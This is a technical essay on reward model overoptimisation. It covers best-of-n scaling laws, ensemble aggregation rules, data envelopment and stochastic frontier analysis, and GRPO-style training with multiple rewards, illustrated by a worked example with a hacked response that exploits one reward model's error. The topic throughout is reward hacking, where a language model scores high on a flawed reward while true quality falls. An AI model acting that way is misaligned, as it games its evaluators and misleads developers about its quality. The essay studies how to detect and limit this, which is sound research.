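In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of paid human judges. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on this "gold" model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then used a small model to pick the best of n responses and scored the winner with the gold model. As n increased, the small model's own score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

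Their formula uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected responses differ from the language model's ordinary output. For best-of-n it is

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √D, the gain in gold score was close to

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly with n, from 1.35 at n = 16 to 2.43 at 1,000 and 3.16 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

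Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, which requires errors of another kind, such as reward hacking. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, each extra point of reward adds half a point of quality on average, so the gold score keeps rising. Suppose instead that honest responses have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly, but one response in 100 is a hack with a quality of −2 that outscores every honest response. The selected response then has an expected quality of 0.91 for n = 4, 1.21 for n = 16 and 0.28 for n = 64.

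*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) bases its definition of hacking on this pattern. Hacking occurs when, beyond some threshold, more selection lowers the true reward while the reward model's score still rises. The threshold can be low. Frick and colleagues saw many reward models over-optimise on programming problems with no more than 32 responses to choose from. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) selected from up to 512 responses from a small Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and ended at 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

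More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, D)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100 million raises √(ln M) by only 41%. Since D is close to ln n, their theory implies that drawing more responses stops helping once n is well above the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt.

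### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

A group of reward models that all predict the same quality is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_K of K reward models:

mean: r̄ = (1/K) Σ rₖ
minimum: min over k of rₖ
variance penalty: r̄ − λ × (1/K) Σ (rₖ − r̄)²

The last two are pessimistic aggregation methods because disagreement lowers the combined score. With the minimum, a bad response can score high only if every reward model overrates it.

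Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and took the gold scores from a larger model. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Without flipped labels, all three rules, the mean and the two pessimistic ones, improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. With flipped labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, and of the three rules only the mean over-optimised.

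Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less encouraging results for pessimism. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. When they selected summaries of Reddit posts with a single large reward model, the selected summaries beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. The mean was usually the best way to combine scores, or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, although both pessimistic rules slightly beat the mean with smaller reward models on the summarization task.

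A more recent comparison, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), also found little difference between rules for combining reward models. It used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Selecting by the minimum score or with a variance penalty gave a correct answer for 13 problems each, compared with 12 for the mean and 9 for the best single reward model. The language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so this test could have missed a moderate difference. The existing evidence supports using several reward models more strongly than it supports any particular rule for combining them.

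### Errors that every reward model shares

None of these rules can correct an error that all the reward models make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors by training language models against their ensembles. In one case, about half of a dialogue model's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. The same thing happened with three of the five reward models individually. Their summarisation model's summaries doubled in length, again because all the reward models in the ensemble scored longer summaries higher.

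Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the scores can separate an error the reward models share from real quality. This limit also applies to stochastic frontier analysis. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or a test of correctness.

Their analysis also shows that the variance penalty misses errors the reward models share, because those errors cause no disagreement. Averaging doesn't remove them either. The penalty responds to the disagreement caused by errors that differ between models, but averaging already reduces those errors. In one of their audits, four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as 1.5 independent ones would have.

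*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on an average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the models share the same errors. The paper also finds that best-of-n comes close to the highest average reward possible at a given divergence, which is a disadvantage when the reward is wrong.

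Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they penalize these by subtracting a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. At n = 512, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. However, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so some of the benefit came from relying less on a reward model that was poor at those tasks. The method might catch H, the hacked response, if its padding is unusual, but it could also reject an unusually good answer.

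Pessimism may also help when choosing the reward models themselves. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt was a better predictor than its average accuracy of how people would rate a language model trained with it.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat a response's reward as uncertain. With an ensemble, each of the K reward models starts with a probability of 1/K of being right. An imaginary adversary then changes these probabilities to q₁, …, q_K to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price for moving away from equal probabilities:

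pessimistic reward = min over q of [ Σ qₖrₖ + β Σ qₖ ln(Kqₖ) ]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal probabilities, and β sets the price. The adversary's best choice makes qₖ proportional to e^(−rₖ/β). If we substitute this into the formula, the terms Σ qₖrₖ cancel, which leaves

pessimistic reward = −β ln[ (1/K) Σ e^(−rₖ/β) ]

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities, and the result is the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest reward, and the result is the minimum. If the uncertain reward has a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

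The optimistic branch reverses the signs:

optimistic reward = β ln[ (1/K) Σ e^(rₖ/β) ]

Hahami and colleagues derive it from a Bayesian argument in which e^(r/β) is the probability that a response is optimal. Averaging this probability over the possible rewards favours responses whose rewards are uncertain, because the exponential gives extra weight to high values. As β approaches 0, the result approaches the highest reward. The table shows both branches for the six responses.

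| Response | Optimistic, β → 0 (maximum) | Optimistic, β = 5 | Mean | Pessimistic, β = 5 | Pessimistic, β → 0 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.10 | 5.5 | 4.90 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 6.10 | 5.5 | 4.90 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4.52 | 4.5 | 4.48 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4.52 | 4.5 | 4.48 | 4 |
| H | 10 | 7.30 | 5.5 | 3.70 | 1 |

H ranks first under both optimistic rules, ties with A and C behind B under the mean, and ranks last under both pessimistic rules. B ranks first in the last three columns. The minimum also ranks A and C below D and E, although A and C have higher means. A mild variance penalty avoids this. Any λ between 0.05 and about 0.17 ranks B first, then A and C, then D and E, and H last.

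A large penalty can give absurd scores. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues, H scores −4.6, far below both of its rewards, while the exact formula with the matching β of 1 gives 1.7. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because the terms it leaves out are hard to estimate. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also set β equal to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training. Best-of-n has no such penalty, so the developer has to choose β or λ another way, preferably by checking the selected responses against gold scores.

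### Why data envelopment analysis is optimistic

The probabilities in this formula are non-negative and add up to 1, so we can read them as weights on the reward models. Both branches therefore set the weights separately for each response. The optimistic branch uses weights that favour the response, and when β is 0 it can move them any distance without penalty. Data envelopment analysis also gives each response its most favourable weights without penalty, which puts it at the optimistic end.

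It differs from the maximum only in that a response can also score 1 by leading at balanced weights. B therefore scores 1 alongside C and H, although the maximum ranks it fourth. This difference does not prevent H from scoring 1.

A bad response therefore needs only one reward model to overrate it, provided that model gives it the highest score. Suppose each of five reward models has an independent 5% chance of greatly overrating a bad response. There is a 23% chance that at least one does, and about a one in three million chance that all five do. Real reward models share errors, so the second figure is far too low, but adding reward models still tends to make data envelopment analysis more likely to select a bad response and the minimum score less likely to.

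The minimum has the opposite weakness, since a single reward model can reject a good response by underrating it. If the chance of that is also 5% for each model, a good response has a 23% chance of being rejected. A large sample makes this less serious, because another good response can often replace the rejected one, whereas a single hacked response is enough to make the selection fail.

### Worst-case weights

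Data envelopment analysis has a pessimistic version too. Athanassoglou (2014), in *Revisiting worst-case DEA for composite indicators*, keeps the same ratio but chooses the weights that make it as low as possible:

worst(o) = min over w ≥ 0 of [ w·yₒ / max over j of w·yⱼ ]

where at least one weight is positive. Let Mᵢ be the highest score on reward i in the reference set. For positive rewards, the result is simply the response's lowest fraction of the best score on any reward:

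worst(o) = min over i of yᵢₒ / Mᵢ

Let ρ be the right-hand side. Putting all the weight on the reward where the fraction is lowest gives a ratio of exactly ρ, so the worst case is at most ρ. It is also at least ρ, because yᵢₒ is at least ρMᵢ on every reward, and therefore at least ρ times any other response's score. The weighted sum of response o is then at least ρ times the leader's for any choice of weights.

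The first reward has a maximum of 10 and the second a maximum of 8. Response A gets 8/10 of the first maximum and 3/8 of the second, so its worst-case score is 0.375. The last column of the table gives the worst-case score based on differences instead of ratios.

| Response | Best-case weights | Worst-case weights | Worst-case weights, without H | Largest gap to the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
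| A | 0.963 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 7 |
| D | 0.759 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| E | 0.767 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6 |
| H | 1 | 0.125 | – | 7 |

With worst-case weights, B comes first and H last, as they do when ranked by minimum score. Athanassoglou uses a similar example, in which one unit has scores of 9,999 and 1 and another has 5,000 on both. Both units get 1 with best-case weights, but with worst-case weights the first gets 0.0002 and the second gets 0.50.

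An earlier version by Zhou, Ang and Poh (2007) compares each unit with the worst performer instead of the best. A unit gets the lowest possible score if it comes last under at least one set of weights. C, D, E and H all do, so this version gives the hacked response the same score as three honest ones.

A response's score under worst-case weights does not depend on the rewards' units of measurement, whereas the minimum of its rewards does. But unlike the minimum, the score depends on the other responses. The others are compared with H's 10 on reward 1, so including H lowers B's score from 0.75 to 0.60 and C's from 0.375 to 0.30.

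Both rules also depend on the rewards' arbitrary zero points. If a developer adds 5 to every response's reward 2, the minimum ranks A first with 8, and H ties with B for second at 6. The developer should therefore centre each reward model's scores before applying either rule. Gao and colleagues did this by setting the average reward of the starting language model's responses to 0.

The largest gap to the best score avoids this problem because it is the worst-case form of the directional distance along (1, 1). B is still first, but C, an honest response, now ties for last with H, the hacked one, because the error in reward 1 inflates H's score to seven points above C's.

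### When disagreement isn't error

The argument for pessimism assumes that the reward models are all meant to measure the same thing. Hahami and colleagues treat the spread of scores as uncertainty about one reward, and Afrin and Shihab assume that one target quality underlies all the scores. If reward 1 measures helpfulness and reward 2 measures harmlessness, the gap between A's scores reflects a difference between those two qualities in the response, which is not a reason to doubt it.

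In that case, pessimistic rules penalise legitimate specialists. The minimum, worst-case weights and the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 all rank D above A, yet a user who puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness would value A at 6.5 and D at 4.7. This doesn't change the selection here because B wins anyway. Without B, the minimum would select D or E, although A would suit this user much better and C would suit someone who cares mostly about harmlessness. Data envelopment analysis gives both A and C high scores, 0.963 and 1.

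The choice of rule therefore depends on what the rewards measure. If they all predict the same quality, the mean is a reasonable default because the pessimistic rules have gained little on human preference data. A modest variance penalty makes sense when n is large or individual reward models sometimes make very large errors. The minimum suits cases where sending a bad response is much worse than missing a good one. Data envelopment analysis with free weights is a poor choice here because there are no differing priorities for the weights to represent.

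If the rewards measure different qualities and the developer trusts them, the developer can use the free disposal hull to produce a shortlist, then choose from it using the user's own weights. If a quality such as harmlessness must reach a minimum level, the developer can first discard responses below that level. A fixed threshold is easier to explain than a worst-case score, and it doesn't penalise responses for being weak on optional qualities.

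Most real collections of reward models need both approaches. The developer can group the models by the quality they measure, combine the scores within each group pessimistically, and then build the frontier from the group scores. Suppose reward 1 is one of three helpfulness models, and the other two give H a 4 but agree with reward 1 about the other responses. Taking the minimum helpfulness score changes H's rewards to (4, 1), so A, B, D and E all dominate it. The other responses keep their rewards, and A, B and C form the frontier. This removes the hacked response from the frontier without penalising the specialists, but only because the helpfulness models disagree about H. If all three gave it a 10, H would stay on the frontier, and the developer would need evidence from outside the ensemble to detect the error.

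## Training a model on frontier-type scores

A developer can train a language model to produce more good responses instead of choosing among the ones it produces. One widely used training method already compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a frontier score would be easy to use in it.

### Reinforcement within a group

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, the language model first writes a group of responses to a prompt, often four or eight. Each response i gets a score sᵢ, which the algorithm converts into an advantage:

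Aᵢ = (sᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage has a larger effect, up to a limit that keeps each step small.

If the score is the plain sum of the two rewards, the six responses' scores have a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. B gets an advantage of 1.34, D and E get −1.34, and A, C and H get 0.45. Training therefore reinforces the hacked response, H, though less strongly than B.

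*GRRM* (2026) points out that a response is reinforced only if it beats the group average, so a reward model that ranks responses wrongly pushes training in the wrong direction. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) drops such groups because they provide no learning signal.

### A frontier score as the reward

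As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained a language model on a score from data envelopment analysis or stochastic frontier analysis. Searches of preprints and the wider web found only precedents from other fields. *Reinforcement Learning With Data Envelopment Analysis and Conditional Value-At-Risk* (Lee and Chen, 2024) uses data envelopment analysis to estimate the reward for a program that plans the capacity of American power plants. It reports that the program's suggested adjustments could improve efficiency by 8.3%. *A Multi-Objective Optimization Method Combining Generalized Data Envelopment Analysis and Genetic Algorithms* (Yun, Nakayama and colleagues, 2000) uses a generalised version to find frontiers in optimisation problems. How a frontier score would behave in GRPO therefore has to be inferred from the formulas.

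The first problem is that B, C and H tie with a frontier score of 1, so each gets an advantage of 0.79. Training favours them over D and E but doesn't favour B over H. If the model could produce only these six responses, and B, C and H were equally common at the start, it would end up producing those three in roughly equal amounts. All the responses in each group would then have the same score, and training would stop with about a third of the responses hacked.

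More reward models make ties more common. With eight independent reward models, the chance that one of two responses dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. A group of four responses contains six pairs, so there is at least a 95% chance that none of the four dominates another. Under the free disposal hull, all four would then score 1, and the money spent generating them would produce no training signal.

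GRPO can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in advantage. Suppose that in a group of A, B, C and H, A scores 0.963 and the others score 1. A's advantage is then −1.73 and the others' is 0.58. These advantages would be the same if A scored 0.50, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Training therefore strongly discourages A, an honest response, for being slightly inside a frontier that H helped to set. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, would give A an advantage of only −0.03.

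One extreme response can also change how training treats all the others. If X, the poor response that both reward models score at 12, is added to the original six, B's frontier score falls to 0.5 and its advantage drops from 0.79 to −0.70, while H still gets 0.94. With the plain sum, B would also fall below the average, but only to −0.09, and it would stay ahead of the other five.

Xu and colleagues measured a similar instability in a method that discards responses scoring above the group average on one reward and below it on another. They kept a response fixed and replaced the rest of its group. In groups of four, this changed the decision to keep or discard the response in 9.15% of cases with two rewards and 15.92% with three. In groups of 64, the figures were 5.43% and 6.09%. Frontier scores could be even less stable, because they depend on the most extreme responses instead of the average.

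Finally, the frontier is set by the group's own responses. If every response doubled both its rewards, all the frontier scores would stay the same. This doesn't make the GRPO update any worse, because the doubling wouldn't change it under an ordinary reward either. But the average frontier score is useless as a measure of progress. It could even rise because the responses had become more alike, since six copies of D would all score 1.

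A developer could instead score each response against a fixed reference set and allow scores above 1. That would make progress visible, break most ties and stop new responses from affecting each other's scores, but it would also strengthen the incentive to hack. If the reference set contains A to E, a new response with rewards of (7, 7), one point better than B on both, scores 1.17, while H scores 1.25. H's score would also keep rising with reward 1, whereas within a group it could not exceed 1.

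With one reward model and both standard deviations at 1, stochastic frontier analysis instead weakens the incentive to hack without reversing it, because a response's expected shortfall changes less at the top of the scale than at the bottom. For five responses with residuals of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, training on the shortfall instead of the raw reward lowers the best response's advantage from 1.41 to 1.13 and the worst one's from −1.41 to −1.66. The wrong skewness problem would also make about 40% of groups of 16 useless for training, because every estimated shortfall in them, and so every advantage, would be zero.

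### Normalising each reward

Researchers have tried several other ways to use multiple rewards in GRPO, most of which keep a weighted sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that the reward with the largest variance dominates the sum. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards, which makes both correlations 0.71.

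Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for readability and one for accuracy. In one example, the model trained with GRPO produced an English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability, because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model wrote in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. On a simulated robot arm with four rewards, MO-GRPO earned 1.48 per step and GRPO 1.29, but the standard deviations were about 0.25, so the difference could be due to chance.

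Like the directional distance, the method does not depend on each reward's zero point. It also does not depend on the rewards' original units, but the drawback is that the group determines the units instead.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate normalisation and then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. The paper argues that GRPO loses information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so passing both tests counts for more than passing one. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME by up to 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In a tool-calling experiment, a variant that skipped the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO on correctness but did not learn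 the required format.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model may concentrate on an easy reward however the rewards are weighted. They therefore give the easy reward only if the response reaches a threshold on the harder one. This prevents a high score on one reward from making up for failure on another. Neither a weighted sum nor data envelopment analysis prevents that.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the sum alone and change what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between rewards, so rewards with large scales dominate it. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation:

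Aᵢ = (sᵢ − group mean) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. All responses in a group share the same denominator, so they rank in the same order as in GRPO, and only the size of the update changes. In the example, the correlation of −0.88 gives a denominator of 0.48, which raises B's advantage from 1.34 to 3.12 and H's from 0.45 to 1.04. The method therefore takes larger steps when rewards conflict. It also makes the advantages depend on the rewards' units again, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the advantages by 10.

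Averaged over four sets of programming problems, the share solved was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, depending on model size. In the same experiments, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three of the four sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the fourth. GDPO's separate normalisation thus looks less effective in the CorrGRPO paper's tests than in the GDPO paper's.

### Hypervolume

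The hypervolume of a set of responses is the area they dominate above a chosen reference point, or the volume if there are more than two rewards. For the six responses and a reference point of (0, 0), it is the area of the free disposal hull, which is 50. Removing B or C would reduce it by 6, removing A by 4 and removing H by 2. Removing D or E would change nothing. B and C still tie, but H now ranks last of the four responses that share a free disposal hull score of 1. The ranking depends on the reference point. If the reference point's value on reward 2 were −4 instead of 0, removing H would reduce the hypervolume by 10, and H would rank first.

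Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, apply the measure to whole checkpoints. After each training step, they test the model on held-out problems and compare its average rewards with an archive of the best earlier results. If ΔHV is the hypervolume that the new checkpoint adds, they multiply all rewards in the next step by

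0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

The multiplier is 0.5 when the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. The archive doesn't change with the current group, so progress stays visible.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With equal weights and the RLOO training method, accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.823, clarity rose from 0.940 to 0.955, and the average response shrank from 720 to 639 tokens. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 under weights that favoured it but fell from 0.832 to 0.825 under equal weights. The GRPO results are hard to interpret because a multiplier shared by all responses cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Unless their version omits that division, the differences are probably random variation between training runs.

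Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, use a related idea for single responses. For each reward, they add 0.1 to a response's lead over the worst response in the group and cap the sum at 0.99, then multiply the results across rewards. If we divide the example's rewards by 10 to fit this scale, B gets 0.24, A 0.18, D 0.12, E 0.10, and C and H 0.08 each. The product favours balance, whereas data envelopment analysis gives a full score for a single strength. However, the product penalises C, an honest specialist, as heavily as H.

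Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to summarise news articles. It averaged 0.943 over four quality scores, compared with 0.922 for GRPO with a plain sum, and the standard deviation across the four fell from 0.023 to 0.016. The same automatic evaluator produced both the training rewards and the final scores, so the results do not rule out reward hacking.

### Ranking by dominance

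The closest relative of the free disposal hull among these methods is ParetoPO, from *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*. It sorts a group into layers of dominance, and its first layer contains exactly the responses with a free disposal hull score of 1. If there are N layers, a response in layer ρ gets

A = N − ρ + 1 + β(R − 0.5)

where R is its weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the layer, and β is at most 1. Weights therefore decide the order within a layer but cannot lift a response above a better layer.

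The table compares the advantages of the six responses under five scores. Each column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the columns are comparable. The last column uses the layers alone, with β = 0.

| Response | Plain sum | Each reward normalised | Data envelopment analysis | Product of leads | Dominance layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.34 | 1.41 | 0.79 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
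| C | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.91 | 0.71 |
| D | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.44 | −0.23 | −1.41 |
| E | −1.34 | −1.28 | −1.37 | −0.57 | −1.41 |
| H | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.79 | −0.91 | 0.71 |

Only the product discourages H, and data envelopment analysis encourages it most. ParetoPO's weights can break the tie in the first layer either way. With β = 1, equal weights rank B first, but weights of 0.7 and 0.3 rank H first.

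ParetoPO trained models to solve problems correctly with few calls to an outside tool. On the MATH500 set, a ParetoPO model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 80.0% of problems with an average of 0.9 calls per problem. Training for accuracy alone gave 77.8% with 2.1 calls, and MO-GRPO gave 71.2% with 2.0. Replacing the dominance ranking with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered ParetoPO's accuracy to 77.0%, so the ranking seems to help. Accuracy fell to 71.5% when its weight was only 0.2, although the paper describes the method as robust to the choice of weights.

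Xu and colleagues use dominance between pairs instead of layers. Whether one response dominates another depends only on those two, so the rest of the group cannot change it. Their method, GPDPO, starts by leaving responses with conflicting rewards out of the main update. It then looks for pairs in which one response dominates the other and at least one was left out, and adds a loss for each:

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−β(u₁ − u₂)))]

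Here u₁ is the average change per token in the dominating response's log-probability since the model wrote it, and u₂ is the same quantity for the dominated response. Lowering the loss makes the dominating response more likely relative to the dominated one. The loss adjusts only responses that the main update left out.

In the example, the main update leaves out A, C, E and H. B dominates E, so the extra loss makes E less likely. H isn't in a pair like this and gets no direct reinforcement, but the honest specialists A and C don't get any either. In real tool-calling data, 23% of the responses left out under two rewards contained exactly the right calls, and 27% of those left out under three rewards did. GPDPO outperformed GRPO and GDPO on API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, with both sizes of Qwen3 that Xu and colleagues tried.

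### Points that no weights can reach

Supporters of dominance ranking and of changing weights both argue that a fixed weighted sum misses part of the frontier. Lu and colleagues explain why using a plot of two rewards, where all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum moves this line outward to the last attainable point. In the example, that point is never A, because A lies behind the line from B to H.

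Data envelopment analysis has the same limitation, because a response scores 1 only if some set of weights puts it first. Flexible weights therefore select only responses that some fixed weights could also select. Dominance ranking puts A in the first layer with B.

It is less clear how much such dents matter for training. A random mixture of B and H beats A on average, so a model that can produce any mixture has no dents in its attainable averages. Lu and colleagues reply that a real network's averages depend on its parameters in a non-convex way. That is plausible, but ParetoPO's better results don't settle whether dents matter, because the ranking also changes the size of the updates.

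### Interference between objectives

Training on a combined score can improve some rewards while making others worse. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but lowered accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum showed this trade-off, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the method.

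Lu and Jiang derive a rule for small training steps of size η. If s is the combined score, the average of reward m changes by approximately

η × Cov(rₘ, s)

where the covariance is across the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward improves if responses with high combined scores also tend to score high on that reward. Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises a reward's weight when its covariance falls below a target. On MATH-500, this raised final accuracy from 0.358 under fixed weights to 0.435, although accuracy still ended 0.101 below its peak.

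The rule applies to frontier scores if we treat the scores of the six responses as fixed. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the covariance between reward 2 and the weighted sum is −1.8, so training would lower reward 2. With scores from data envelopment analysis, the covariances are 0.106 for reward 1 and 0.010 for reward 2. Both rewards would improve, so the frontier score does better here than badly chosen weights, but reward 2 would improve only about a tenth as fast as reward 1. Without the hacked response, H, both covariances would be 0.065. Including H therefore removes most of the improvement in reward 2 and speeds up the rise in reward 1, which H exploits.

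## Testing a frontier score before relying on it

Nobody knows the true shortfall of a real response, so a developer cannot check a frontier score directly. Economists have the same problem with firms, so they test the methods on simulated firms whose shortfall and noise they set themselves. Regulators also have years of experience with scores for real firms.

### When the methods recover true shortfall

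Badunenko, Henderson and Kumbhakar (2011), in *When, Where and How to Perform Efficiency Estimation*, simulated groups of 50, 100 and 200 firms with two inputs and one output, 2,000 times for each setting. They compared data envelopment analysis, bootstrapped to correct for small samples, with a version of stochastic frontier analysis that assumes no formula for the frontier. The results depended mainly on the ratio of the standard deviation of shortfall to that of noise. The table shows the results for 200 firms, with the paper's rank correlations converted into the share of pairs of firms ranked in the right order.

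| Shortfall-to-noise ratio | Average error, data envelopment analysis | Average error, stochastic frontier analysis | Pairs in the right order, data envelopment analysis | Pairs in the right order, stochastic frontier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.006 | −0.015 | 87% | 90% |
| 1 | −0.062 | −0.006 | 71% | 73% |
| 0.2 | −0.083 | −0.028 | 55% | 56% |

At a ratio of 5, both methods worked well. At a ratio of 1, data envelopment analysis overstated shortfall by about 0.06 on average, roughly ten times as much as stochastic frontier analysis did. Its average error was only −0.032 with 50 firms, but grew with more data because larger groups contain larger lucky errors. At a ratio of 0.2, the rankings were little better than random, and both methods could place one of the best firms among the worst.

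At a ratio of 1, shown in the middle row, both methods identified the best and worst firms fairly well and failed mostly in the middle of the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants only the top response.

Badunenko and colleagues advise analysts to estimate the ratio with stochastic frontier analysis first, and to give up if it is well below 1. But in their own simulations, when the true ratio was 0.2, the median estimate was 1.2 with 50 firms and 0.8 with 200, so unusable data can pass the check. The researchers also replaced every sample that had the wrong skewness. When they kept those samples, stochastic frontier analysis gave nearly every firm in them a score close to 1.

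The two methods agreed to very different degrees on three real data sets. For 81 American power plants, with an estimated ratio of 4.1, both methods gave an average score of 0.73 and the rank correlation was 0.81. For 473 manufacturing industries, the estimated ratio was close to zero. Stochastic frontier analysis scored all of them at 0.9998, while data envelopment analysis gave scores from 0.08 to 0.76. For 3,249 Norwegian forest owners, the ratio was 1.2, which the simulations suggest is tolerable, yet the two methods ranked the owners in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the paper doesn't discuss why.

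Older evidence is just as mixed. Dubouskaya (2006), in *Relative Performance of DEA and SFA in Response to Multicollinearity*, reviews a study of 186 American hospitals in which the two methods' scores correlated at 0.13 to 0.26, and one of 575 financial institutions in which the rank correlation was below 0.02. The review also covers a 1993 simulation with results more favorable to data envelopment analysis. Average absolute errors were between 0.03 and 0.11, and in small samples a simple stochastic frontier was more accurate than data envelopment analysis only once noise reached 17% to 45% of output. With high noise, both methods' errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.4.

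Oh and Shin (2026), in *Mitigation effect on the efficiency mismeasurement of deterministic data envelopment analysis*, correct data envelopment analysis for noise. They estimate each unit's noise with stochastic frontier analysis, subtract it from the output and then run data envelopment analysis on what remains. They tested this in 72 combinations of noise and shortfall, each with 100 simulated data sets of 100 units. Plain data envelopment analysis was more accurate only when noise was less than about 0.15 times shortfall. Above that level, the correction usually helped. In most settings, it also did at least as well as chance-constrained data envelopment analysis, which allows for noise by letting the frontier's constraints fail with a small probability.

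The exact threshold may not carry over to other data because Oh and Shin define efficiency as a ratio of logarithms of output. This ratio changes with the units of output, much as a radial score changes when a reward's zero point moves. Their correction also handles only one output, so it would need extending to work with several rewards.

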